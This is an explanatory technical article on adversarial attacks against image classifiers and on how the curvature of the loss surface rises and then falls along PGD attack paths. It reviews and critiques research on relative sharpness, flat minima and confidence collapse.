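# Do adversarial examples reach flat regions of the loss surface, and what does that mean for robustness?

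## Adversarial attacks, loss surfaces and what "flat" can mean

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) kept running a standard attack on image classifiers after the predicted label had flipped. At every step, they measured how sharp the loss surface was with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The surface grew sharper up to the flip and then became very flat, while the prediction stayed wrong.

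The same group added theory and further experiments in a second paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Since the 1990s, many researchers have taken flatness as a sign that a trained network will do well on new data and, more recently, that it will resist attack. How much the group's finding counts against this idea depends on what was flat, because the literature uses the word in several ways.

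### From an image to an attack

A classifier takes an input x and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₖ for k classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)),

and the model predicts the class with the largest one. That largest probability is the model's confidence, whether or not the class is right. In most image networks the last step is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and the last layer multiplies the features by its weights w, so that z = wφ(x).

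The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For an input whose true class is y, the loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 6.9 when it is 0.001, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

Training changes the weights to lower this loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

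x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

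xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. FGSM is the case of a single step with α = ε, starting from the clean image. The sequence of intermediate images is the attack path. Walter and colleagues ran ten steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit after four steps, and later steps can only hold it there or turn it round. Nothing in the formula checks the predicted label. Once the label has flipped, PGD goes on raising the loss of the true class for as long as it runs.

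The final loss of such a run is fairly repeatable. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss climbed steadily and soon levelled off, and the final values clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart.

### Curvature and the flat-minima hypothesis

A loss surface is the loss as a function of many variables, such as the model's weights or the pixels of its input. The gradient is the surface's slope at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes its curvature, or how the slope changes as one moves away. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of those curvatures, so it summarizes in one number how strongly the surface bends on average.

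Interest in flatness began with the loss as a function of the network's weights. In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* described an algorithm that searches for a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about equally small. Many weights in a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than in a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. They expected this to reduce overfitting, on the principle that shorter descriptions generalise better. Their argument concerned new data from the same source as the training data and did not consider adversarial attacks.

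Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the sharpness of a minimum can change while the network's function stays the same, an objection that every later measure of flatness has had to meet. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number a and divide the weights of the next layer by a, and the network still computes the same function. But the block of the Hessian belonging to the first of these layers is multiplied by 1/a², so a = 0.1 makes it a hundred times larger. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has a counterpart that computes the same function and is arbitrarily sharp. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum of these networks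 is infinitely flat.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure, relative flatness, that multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. For every pair of rows in one layer's weight matrix, it multiplies the rows' inner product by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian, then adds up the results. When the layer's weights grow by a factor a, the inner products grow by a² and the Hessian shrinks by a², so the measure stays the same. Across 110 trained versions of a small image network, relative flatness tracked the gap between training and test performance more closely than the plain Hessian trace and three other measures did.

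Walter and colleagues use a simpler version of it, and because low values mean a flat surface they call it relative sharpness:

κ = ‖w‖² · Tr(H).

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared last-layer weights, and H is the Hessian of the loss in those weights. A later section splits κ into factors, one of which depends on the model's confidence. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that, in general, a surface may bend strongly even when the trace is small, because positive and negative curvatures can cancel. This cannot happen in the last layer of a softmax classifier with cross-entropy, since the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues. A trace near zero therefore means that the surface bends very little in every direction.

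*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this simplification lets κ differ between networks with identical outputs. Adding the same vector to every row of w shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes ‖w‖², and κ with it, without any upper limit. Even the ordinary convention of fixing one class's row at zero doubles κ on average, compared with a matrix whose rows average to zero. This is a real problem for comparing two networks by κ, but it does much less harm to the finding about attack paths. The weights stay the same along a path, so a shift of this kind multiplies every point of the curve by the same constant and preserves the rise and fall. And since κ is an upper bound on the full relative flatness, a κ close to zero forces the full measure close to zero too. The peak in κ is weaker evidence of a peak in the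 full measure, because an upper bound can rise when the quantity it bounds does not.

The hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better remains in dispute. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without common methods for improving generalisation, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat minima. The models trained with these methods often reached sharper minima, even by measures unaffected by the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues, yet often generalised better. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still lists the link between flatness and generalisation as a subtle heuristic.

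### From changed inputs to changed weights

Why would anyone expect flatness in the weights to bear on changes to the input? For a linear model the reason is one line of algebra. The model computes wx, and for any small change dx to a nonzero input there is a change dw to the weights with the same effect:

w(x + dx) = (w + dw)x.

With weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (1, 1), the score w·x is 1. Changing the input to (1.1, 0.9) raises the score to 1.3, and so does changing the weights to (2.15, −0.85) instead. If the loss surface is flat in the weights, this weight change hardly affects the loss, so the input change hardly affects it either.

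Petzka and colleagues apply the same identity to the last layer of a deep network. If a matrix A describes the change to the features, then w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. The equivalent change to the weights, wA, is proportional to w, so a given relative change in the features is a larger move across the loss surface when the weights are large. This is a second reason for ‖w‖² to appear in the measure. From this they prove that, at a minimum of the training loss, relative flatness approximates the average rise in loss when the features move in random directions. The proof assumes that the true label stays the same close to each training point. They remark that this assumption is natural for adversarial examples, because an image that had really changed class would not count as one. However, the result covers the average over random directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction.

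The identity covers changes to the features, but an attack changes pixels, and the layers in between are nonlinear. A change too small to see can therefore move the features a long way. The equivalent dw is then large, and the loss at w + dw can't be inferred from the shape of the surface close to w. To relate pixel changes to flatness near w, one needs a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, which bounds how far the features can move per unit of change in the image. Walter and colleagues show that if this constant is C, the image moves by at most δ, and the features have length at least r, then the features change by at most Cδ/r relative to their own length, which is a loose bound when C is large.

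### Five ambiguities in "flat"

The derivatives can be taken with respect to the weights or the input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around a clean image, along the gradient and along a random direction, and treats a flatter plot as evidence of robustness. The connection is almost direct, since an attack moves through the same input space that is plotted. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) likewise compute the Hessian with respect to the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image, and stress that this is not the Hessian with respect to the weights. Relative sharpness along an attack path involves both spaces, since the image changes but the derivatives are taken with respect to the weights.

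Slope is different from curvature, since a tilted plane has no curvature but can still be steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues accurately call a surface whose Hessian is zero locally linear, and steep linear functions are easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an FGSM step moves the score by εmn. With 3,072 pixel values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96, although the average pixel value contributes only 0.0003. In their experiments, which used a far larger budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shallow softmax classifier, whose logits are linear in the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked handwritten digits with an average confidence of 79.3%.

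Both quantities enter the distance to a mistake. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label flips, that the slope is g, and that the curvature is ν, greatest in the very direction of the slope. If the surface is well approximated by a quadratic, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find that the smallest successful change has length

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

For c = 1 and g = 1, the length is 1 with no curvature and 0.5 with a curvature of 4. With a slope of 10 and no curvature, it falls to 0.1. They add that a small slope can also mislead, because it may only deprive gradient-based attacks of useful information while adversarial examples still exist nearby, a failure known as gradient masking.

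Whether the loss is flat at an adversarial example can depend on which label it is computed for. Cross-entropy for class y can be written as log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) − z_y. The label appears only in the last term, which is linear in the logits and so has no curvature. The Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights, and therefore relative sharpness, is the same for the true label as for the predicted one, but the slope differs. The derivative with respect to logit j is p_j for every class except y, where it is p_y − 1. In a two-class problem where the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999, the slope in each logit has a magnitude of about 0.001 for the predicted label and 0.999 for the true label. The loss for the predicted label is therefore nearly level, while the loss for the true label is steep and almost straight. Walter and colleagues describe "flat valleys where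 gradients nearly vanish", which fits the loss for the predicted label. However, they plot the loss for the true label, and its last-layer gradient at a confidently misclassified point is close to the largest possible for features of that norm.

Flatness at a point also differs from flatness over a neighbourhood. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their Hessian is exactly zero almost everywhere, however jagged the function is over larger distances. For that reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients at two points a fixed distance apart. Mason-Williams and colleagues include a broadly similar measure for the weights, the average change in loss over 100 nearby weight settings. Relative sharpness is measured at a single point, so it does not by itself show how far the flat region extends.

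A flatness measurement may describe one input or a whole dataset. Petzka and colleagues define relative flatness for the average loss over a sample, at weights that minimise it. Walter and colleagues evaluate their version on one attacked image at a time, at weights that do not minimise that image's loss. In Opazo's illustration of the difference, three training examples share the same input, but two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The slopes of the three losses are then −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which add up to zero, so the average loss is at its minimum even though none of the individual losses is.

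### Two definitions of robustness

Walter and colleagues give two definitions of "robust". Under the first, a classifier is robust at x within radius δ if it predicts the same class for every input at most δ away. Under the second, it is robust if no input within δ has a loss more than some tolerance τ above the loss at x. Arguments from flatness need the second definition, because curvature limits how the loss changes and does not involve predicted labels. Mądry and colleagues also use the loss, training to minimize the average worst-case loss within the perturbation budget.

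A perturbation can meet the loss-based definition without meeting the label-based one, and vice versa. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.999 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.51 but the predicted label doesn't change. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but raises the loss by only 0.04.

With two classes, the prediction is correct exactly when the loss is below log 2, about 0.69 (at log 2 the classes tie). With k classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class has more than half the probability. A loss above log k guarantees a wrong one, because the true class has less than 1/k and some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With ten classes, log k is about 2.30. If the true class has probability 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the prediction is wrong at a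 loss of 0.80. If the true class has 0.2 and the other nine have about 0.089 each, the prediction is correct at a loss of 1.61.

A rise of more than log k therefore always means a misclassification, as Walter and colleagues state. Their proof assumes that every misclassified input has a loss of at least log k, which the example at 0.80 contradicts, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. A limit on how much the loss can rise guarantees the label of a correctly classified image only if the loss starts low enough to stay under the other threshold, log 2, throughout the radius. Neither definition favours the right answer when applied to an image that an attack has already pushed across the decision boundary. Under the label-based definition, a model is robust there if it gives the same wrong class to everything within δ of that image.

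## Sharpness measured along attacks on image classifiers

Walter and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The networks were ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11. Each was trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Training took 100 passes through the data and used no adversarial examples.

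The group then ran its ten-step PGD attack on the test images. It saved every intermediate image with its loss for the true label, and computed relative sharpness at each point. A robustness evaluation normally needs only the last image of each run.

Measuring sharpness at every step of an attack is practical because there is a short formula for the trace of the last layer's Hessian. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so with ten classes this Hessian has about 26 million entries, but the formula uses only the ten probabilities, the 512 features and the weights.

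The curves show the mean of κ over the test images. This mean is also the sharpness of the whole attacked test set, because the trace of an average of matrices is the average of their traces and ‖w‖² stays fixed during an attack. The curves are therefore the same whether flatness is defined for single inputs or for a dataset.

### The rise, the turn and the fall

On CIFAR-10, mean sharpness and mean loss both rise at first. Around step 3 of the attack, sharpness begins to fall and drops to nearly zero, while loss keeps rising until it levels off. This happens in all four networks. The loss axes in the plots run to 40 or more, and even a loss of 20 means the network gives the true class a probability of about 2 in a billion.

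The low mean sharpness at the end of the attack describes misclassified images. Walter and colleagues report in slides about the work that the attack reduces accuracy to about 0%, so too few images keep their correct label to explain the low value.

The sharpness starts to fall after three steps, before any pixel value can have reached the limit of 8/255. Each step is 2/255, so by then no pixel value can be more than 6/255 from the clean image. Pixel values that move in the same direction at every step reach the limit at the fourth, so from the fifth step on, any further rise in the loss must come from pixel values that changed direction earlier or that do so now.

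The turn at "step 3" may come after either the second or the third update, because one of the plots numbers its points from 1 to 11, which fits a clean image followed by ten updates. Either way, the turn comes before the budget can run out.

### CIFAR-100 and single-step attacks

On CIFAR-100, the clean images start in a rather sharp region. The loss rises throughout the attack, which still ends in a very flat region. Walter and colleagues attribute the sharp start to the networks' larger gap between training and test performance on this harder task. This is plausible because a network that generalises less well makes less confident predictions on test images, and the last layer's loss surface is sharpest where confidence is low. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing training images with test images.

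The make-up of the test set may also contribute. Walter and colleagues do not describe removing images that the network misclassifies before any attack, and a harder task has more of them. These images cannot flip from right to wrong, so the explanation that sharpness climbs towards the decision boundary does not apply to them. The later fall in sharpness appears on both datasets, while the size of the initial rise depends on where the images start.

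Walter and colleagues add that a single step, which they equate with FGSM, often already reaches a sharp region, and they take this as a sign that FGSM is weak. One short step can move an image close to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain, without moving it far beyond. But the comparison with FGSM is loose, because the first PGD step points in the same direction as an FGSM step but is only a quarter as long (2/255 instead of 8/255). A full-length FGSM step could pass through the sharp region and end in a flatter one, and the path curves don't include that step.

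### Normalised and raw curves

The main plots rescale each network's mean sharpness to run from 0 to 1, so that four networks with different weights fit on one axis. This makes the shapes easy to compare but can make the loss surface look flatter than it is. If the rescaling subtracts the minimum, the lowest point becomes zero whatever its real value, and a fall from 150 to 100 looks the same as a fall from 150 to 0. This is a real possibility, since in the group's plots for language models the normalised curves run from 0 to 1 while the raw values stay in the thousands.

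The raw curves are therefore the better evidence for the image networks. Their axes run from 0 to 150 on CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 3,000 on CIFAR-100, and Walter and colleagues describe the end points as very flat on this scale too.

A last layer for 100 classes has ten times as many weights as one for ten classes, so if the individual weights are of similar size, ‖w‖² alone multiplies κ by ten. The twentyfold difference between the two axes therefore doesn't mean that the loss surface of CIFAR-100 networks is twenty times as curved. Opazo's objection to comparing networks by κ also applies here.

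### What an average can hide

A mean curve doesn't reliably show how sharpness rises along individual attack paths. Suppose each image's path has a sharpness of 100 at one step and zero at all others, and that this spike comes at step 2 for 30% of the images, step 3 for 40% and step 4 for 30%. The mean sharpness at those steps is then 30, 40 and 30, which looks like a low, broad hill even though every path has a tall, narrow spike.

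The same curve is much better evidence for the fall in sharpness. Last-layer sharpness is never negative, so when the mean is near zero, few images can have a sharpness far above zero. For example, if the final mean is 1% of the peak mean, at most 10% of the images can end with a sharpness above 10% of the peak mean.

For the four image networks, Walter and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation across inputs, so the plots also do not show whether each image's peak coincides with its own change of label. They say that the peak marks the decision boundary, but the support for this comes mainly from the formula for κ. A plot for a single image, with its change of label marked, would test the claim directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests a similar plot of the loss against the number of iterations for a single input, to check that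 an attack is working.

Using a single cut-off on sharpness, Walter and colleagues could also tell individual clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones on WideResNet-28-4 with 92% accuracy. The accuracy was almost the same in all five splits of the data. A few extreme cases therefore don't account for the difference between clean and attacked images. According to their slides, they first found the flat region through a detector of this kind.

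In an independent study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20 steps of PGD on a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Across 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly, the mean loss rose and then levelled off, as it did on CIFAR-10. A large share of the images failed at the first step, which the mean curve does not show. However, each run began at a random point up to 0.1 away from the clean image in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than three times Walter and colleagues' budget, so some of these images may have changed label before the first step. Durgule measured the loss, the direction of the gradients and the time of failure, but not curvature, so the study can only partly check the loss curves and cannot check the sharpness curves.

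### Earlier layers

Flatness in the last layer would matter less if the layers before it stayed sharp. For WideResNet-28-4, Walter and colleagues repeated the measurement in the four preceding layers on 500 images. The short formula does not apply there, so they estimated the traces with Hutchinson's method. In its usual form, the method draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes

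vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

The first sum always equals the trace, because every vᵢ² is 1. The second averages to zero over many draws. Software can compute the product Hv without storing H, so the method works for layers whose Hessian would not fit in memory.

All four earlier layers showed the same rise and fall. The chain rule explains why they should. Let Hₗ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, Wₗ the layer's weights, and Dₗ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Then

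Hₗ₋₁ = WₗᵀDₗHₗDₗWₗ.

Matrix multiplication and ReLU are both linear almost everywhere, so they add no curvature. In a network built from them, all the curvature comes from the loss and passes backwards through the layers. If the curvature is exactly zero at the end of the network, it is also zero in every earlier layer.

Near-zero sharpness in the last layer does not guarantee near-zero sharpness in earlier layers, because every layer multiplies the remaining curvature by its weights twice. Walter and colleagues state that any sharpness measure based on the Hessian reaches its maximum in the last layer, but their plots show otherwise for relative sharpness, with an axis that runs to about 40 for the last layer and to about 1,500 four layers earlier. The curve keeps its shape in the earlier layers, but a value that counts as very flat in one layer may not count as flat in another. The check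 also leaves most of the network unmeasured, since the network is 28 layers deep (the "28" in its name).

### Independent groups, larger images and transformers

As of December 2026, only Walter and colleagues, who have released their code, appear to have published measurements of relative sharpness along an attack path. No one appears to have published such measurements for a vision transformer or for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Independent groups have compared curvature before and after an attack.

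*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) appears to reach the opposite result. The Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a ReLU network with softmax and cross-entropy, its trace equals the trace of the loss Hessian over all the weights, almost everywhere. This trace is therefore close to the measure that Walter and colleagues track, except that it is summed over every layer and omits the factor for weight size.

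Martin and Elster attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of a momentum-based version of FGSM, which cut its accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2%. The trace of the Fisher information was larger for a randomly chosen attacked image than for a randomly chosen clean one about 79% of the time. The figure was 94% for handwritten digits and 86% for photographs of fruit in 116 classes.

The size of the attack may reconcile the two results. Martin and Elster's budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.007, or about 1.8/255, which is less than a single step of Walter and colleagues' attack. An attack that short could stop on the ridge without getting down the other side. On the other two datasets, 52.5% of the digits and 12.8% of the fruit kept their correct label after the attack, so many attacked images probably lay close to a decision boundary. This reading is uncertain because Martin and Elster enlarged the CIFAR-10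 images to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives an attack 49 times as many pixel values to change, so equal budgets are not equally strong. They also measured only the end points. Running their attack for longer and with a larger budget would show whether the Fisher information eventually falls.

If the loss surface is sharper than at the clean image early in an attack and flatter later, a detector that flags unusually high curvature would catch short attacks but miss long ones. A detector that flags unusually low curvature would do the reverse.

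*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) used an attack closer to the original design, with ten PGD steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues took second derivatives with respect to the pixels and the outputs of hidden layers, and summed the absolute values of the entries. The distributions of these sums differed enough between clean and attacked images to help a detector. This confirms that a full-strength attack changes the curvature in those spaces as well. It does not show that the curvature rises and then falls, because they, too, compared only the two ends of the path.

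There is even less evidence from larger images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) maps the loss around finished adversarial examples on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, but for only two images. The maps show the loss as a function of the input, which is a different surface from the one κ measures.

Attention layers in transformers combine parts of the image using weights that they compute from the image itself, and Walter and colleagues note that this can introduce curvature. The chain rule then has an extra term, the layer's second derivative multiplied by the slope of the loss. At a confidently misclassified image, that slope is close to zero for the predicted label and large for the true one. In principle, an early transformer layer could therefore be flat for the predicted label and curved for the true one, even where the last layer is flat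 for both.

Existing work on sharpness in transformers addresses other questions. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) examines whether sharpness predicts performance on new data, using models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, most of them transformers. *SAFER* (2025) looks for the layers of a vision transformer that most need further training against attacks. It reports that the sharpest layers in adversarially trained transformers varied between models but hardly between datasets. It also warns that the outputs of attention, projection and feed-forward layers are not directly comparable. Repeating the earlier-layer check on a transformer would therefore require comparing each layer's sharpness at different points along the attack path, since differences in sharpness between layers would mean little.

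## Why confident predictions make the measured surface flat

Sharpness rises and falls along an attack almost entirely because the confidence of the model's prediction changes at each step. Walter and colleagues derive an exact formula for the last layer's Hessian in which this confidence is a separate factor.

### The formula and its three factors

The last-layer weights affect the loss only through the logits z = wφ. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating once more removes e_y, which is a constant, and leaves the derivatives of the probabilities:

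∂pⱼ/∂zₗ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if l = j, and −pⱼpₗ otherwise.

As a matrix, this is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Each weight multiplies one feature on its way into a logit, so every derivative with respect to a weight contributes one feature value, and two derivatives contribute a product of two:

H = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ φφᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The trace of such a product is the product of the two traces. The first trace is Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which equals 1 − Σpⱼ² because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is ‖φ‖². Relative sharpness is therefore

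κ = ‖w‖² · (1 − Σpⱼ²) · ‖φ‖².

The three factors are weight size, confidence and feature size. Weight size stays fixed during an attack, so only the other two can shape the curve. The confidence factor is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities would differ. It is zero when the model is certain and highest, at 1 − 1/k, when all k classes are equally likely. If c is the confidence, the factor lies between 1 − c and 2(1 − c), because Σpⱼ² is at most c and at least c².

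The true label appears in none of the three factors, so one can compute κ for an image without knowing what it shows. A right answer and a wrong one have the same κ if the probabilities are equally concentrated and the features equally large. The sharpness cut-off that separated clean images from attacked ones is therefore a cut-off on confidence combined with feature size. Walter and colleagues leave comparisons with other detectors to future work, so it is unclear whether their detector does better than a cut-off on confidence alone.

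### Three points along an attack

Suppose a two-class model assigns probability 0.98 to the true class of a clean image. An attack moves the image to the decision boundary and then to a point where the model assigns probability 0.999 to the wrong class. In the table, "slope" is the length of p − e_y, computed once for the true label and once for the label the model predicts.

| Point on the path | Probability of true class | Loss for true label | 1 − Σp² | Slope, true label | Slope, predicted label |
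|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Confident error | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 1.41 | 0.0014 |

If the features kept the same size, κ would rise about thirteenfold on the way to the boundary and then fall to 1/250 of its peak. It would end at about a twentieth of its starting value, because the model's final confidence in the wrong label is higher than its initial confidence in the right one. For κ to stay at its peak, the features would have to become about 16 times as large between the boundary and the end point. Smaller changes in feature size can move the peak or change its height, but not remove the valley.

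With two classes, the loss depends only on the logit of the wrong class minus that of the true class. If this gap is m, then

L = log(1 + eᵐ).

The graph of this function is almost level when m is far below zero and almost a straight line with slope 1 when m is far above it. Nearly all the bending happens in between, and the curvature is greatest at m = 0, where the label flips. In the example, m goes from −3.9 to 6.9.

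The ridge is narrow, with curvature above half its peak only while m is between about −1.8 and 1.8. An attack that raises the loss by 30 in ten steps moves m by roughly three per step. An image can therefore cross most of the ridge between two saved points, so the curves may not show the peak curvature.

At a fixed feature size, sharpness peaks exactly at the decision boundary for two classes, but only approximately there for more. If a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and every other class about 0.067, the confidence factor is 0.8, even though the true class has a clear lead. At a tie between two classes with 0.5 each, the factor is only 0.5. The peak is therefore a good marker of the boundary when two classes share nearly all the probability, but a poor one when the probability is spread across many classes.

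### Low curvature on a steep slope

At the confident error, the slope for the true label is 1.41, just below its maximum of √2, which is the same for any number of classes. The slope in the last-layer weights is this number times the length of the feature vector. If a change in the weights lowers the gap m by 0.5, the loss for the true label falls from 6.91 to 6.41, while the loss for the predicted label rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

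Walter and colleagues' remark about vanishing gradients therefore holds only for the predicted label. In their loss curves, the true label's loss levels off late in the attack even though its slope at the output is close to its maximum, so the cause must be the perturbation budget or something in the earlier layers.

Despite the steep slope, a change of 0.5 in m doesn't alter the wrong prediction, because m would have to fall by 6.9 to restore the correct label. At this point the model is therefore sensitive by the loss-based definition of robustness (with a small tolerance) but stable by the label-based one.

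The slope and curvature in the last layer are both small at the clean image, but a few small steps in pixel space still change the predicted label because the earlier layers can move the features a long way.

### How curvature passes back through the layers

The chain rule given earlier for ReLU layers is a special case. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, give the general rule. Let Hₗ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the values that enter layer l's activation function f. Going back one layer,

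Hₗ₋₁ = BWₗᵀHₗWₗB + D.

B is a diagonal matrix of the first derivatives of f at layer l − 1. D is also diagonal, and each of its entries is the second derivative of f times the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's output. ReLU's second derivative is zero except at its kink, so D is zero there too. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, D generally isn't zero. When the network is confidently wrong, D is small if the loss is computed with the predicted label but can be large if it is computed with the true one, so the valley in the last layer need not extend to earlier layers.

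For ReLU networks, the rule also explains why the valley still appears in earlier layers, although the measured values there are larger. The trace for a hidden layer's weights is again the squared size of the layer's input times the trace of Hₗ. The trace of Hₗ is at most (1 − Σpⱼ²) times the square of the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a change. If they can stretch a change by a factor of 30, the limit is 450 at the decision boundary and 1.8 at the confident error in the table. The surface still becomes much flatter, but the limit is not close to zero.

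Walter and colleagues go further and state that the network's entire Hessian vanishes at a local optimum if the last layer's trace is zero. Their proof treats the weights of one layer at a time. Botev and colleagues' formula for the full Hessian has another term for pairs of weights in different layers, the slope of the loss times the second derivative of the logits. That derivative is not zero even in a purely linear network, because the logits contain products of weights from different layers. Omitting the term makes no difference at a local optimum, where the slope is zero, but it can make a difference at a confident error, which is not an optimum for the true label.

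A low κ at a confident error describes changes to one layer only, as a network with two weights, one per layer, illustrates. The gap is m = w₁w₂. If both weights are 2.63, m is 6.9 and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999. For the true label, the second derivative in each weight alone is 0.007, so the trace is 0.014. But the mixed derivative is about 1.01, which makes the Hessian's eigenvalues about 1.01 and −1.00, and these nearly cancel in the trace. The surface is therefore almost straight when one weight changes but strongly curved when both do. For the predicted label, the eigenvalues are 0.013 and 0.001, so the surface is flat in all directions.

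### Why attention is different

A transformer's self-attention layer uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to compute how much each part of the image should count, then passes the result through a softmax. A third, the value matrix, transforms the content to be mixed.

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the Hessian of one attention layer. By the chain rule, the Hessian includes a term that multiplies the slope of the loss by the layer's second derivatives. This term is zero for the value weights alone but not for the query or key weights, because those act through the layer's softmax, which is curved. When a model is confidently wrong, the loss surface for the true label can therefore be flat with respect to the value weights but still curve with respect to the query weights.

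Ormaniec and colleagues derived this for a single layer with squared error, but the chain rule gives the same kind of term for cross-entropy. The size of the effect is an open question. In an untrained one-block version of the language model GPT-2, they found much smaller Hessian entries for the query weights than for the value weights. This suggests a modest effect, but an untrained model is weak evidence about a trained model that makes a confident error.

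A typical transformer classifier ends in an ordinary linear layer followed by a softmax, so the three-factor formula applies to that layer unchanged. Attention undermines only the step of the argument that goes from the last layer to earlier ones.

### Which losses lose their curvature

Walter and colleagues also prove a more general result, which they call confidence collapse. The last layer's Hessian goes to zero as the probability of the true class, p_y, approaches 1, provided that the loss's second derivative with respect to p_y grows no faster than 1/p_y² and its second derivatives with respect to the other probabilities stay bounded.

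Cross-entropy meets the first condition exactly, since the second derivative of −log p_y is 1/p_y². Focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ so that easy examples count for less, qualifies when γ is at least 1. Squared error also qualifies if it compares the softmax probabilities with the correct answer.

The proof covers confident predictions that are correct, but the valley consists of confident errors. This difference doesn't matter for cross-entropy, because its Hessian doesn't depend on the label. The other losses need a separate check, done here for two classes. When the wrong class has a probability of 0.999, focal loss with γ = 2 has a curvature of about −0.009 in the gap m and a slope of 1.01, so it is nearly straight and steep, like cross-entropy. Squared error on the probabilities has a curvature of about −0.004 and a slope of only 0.004, so for that loss the remark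 about vanishing gradients would also apply to the true label.

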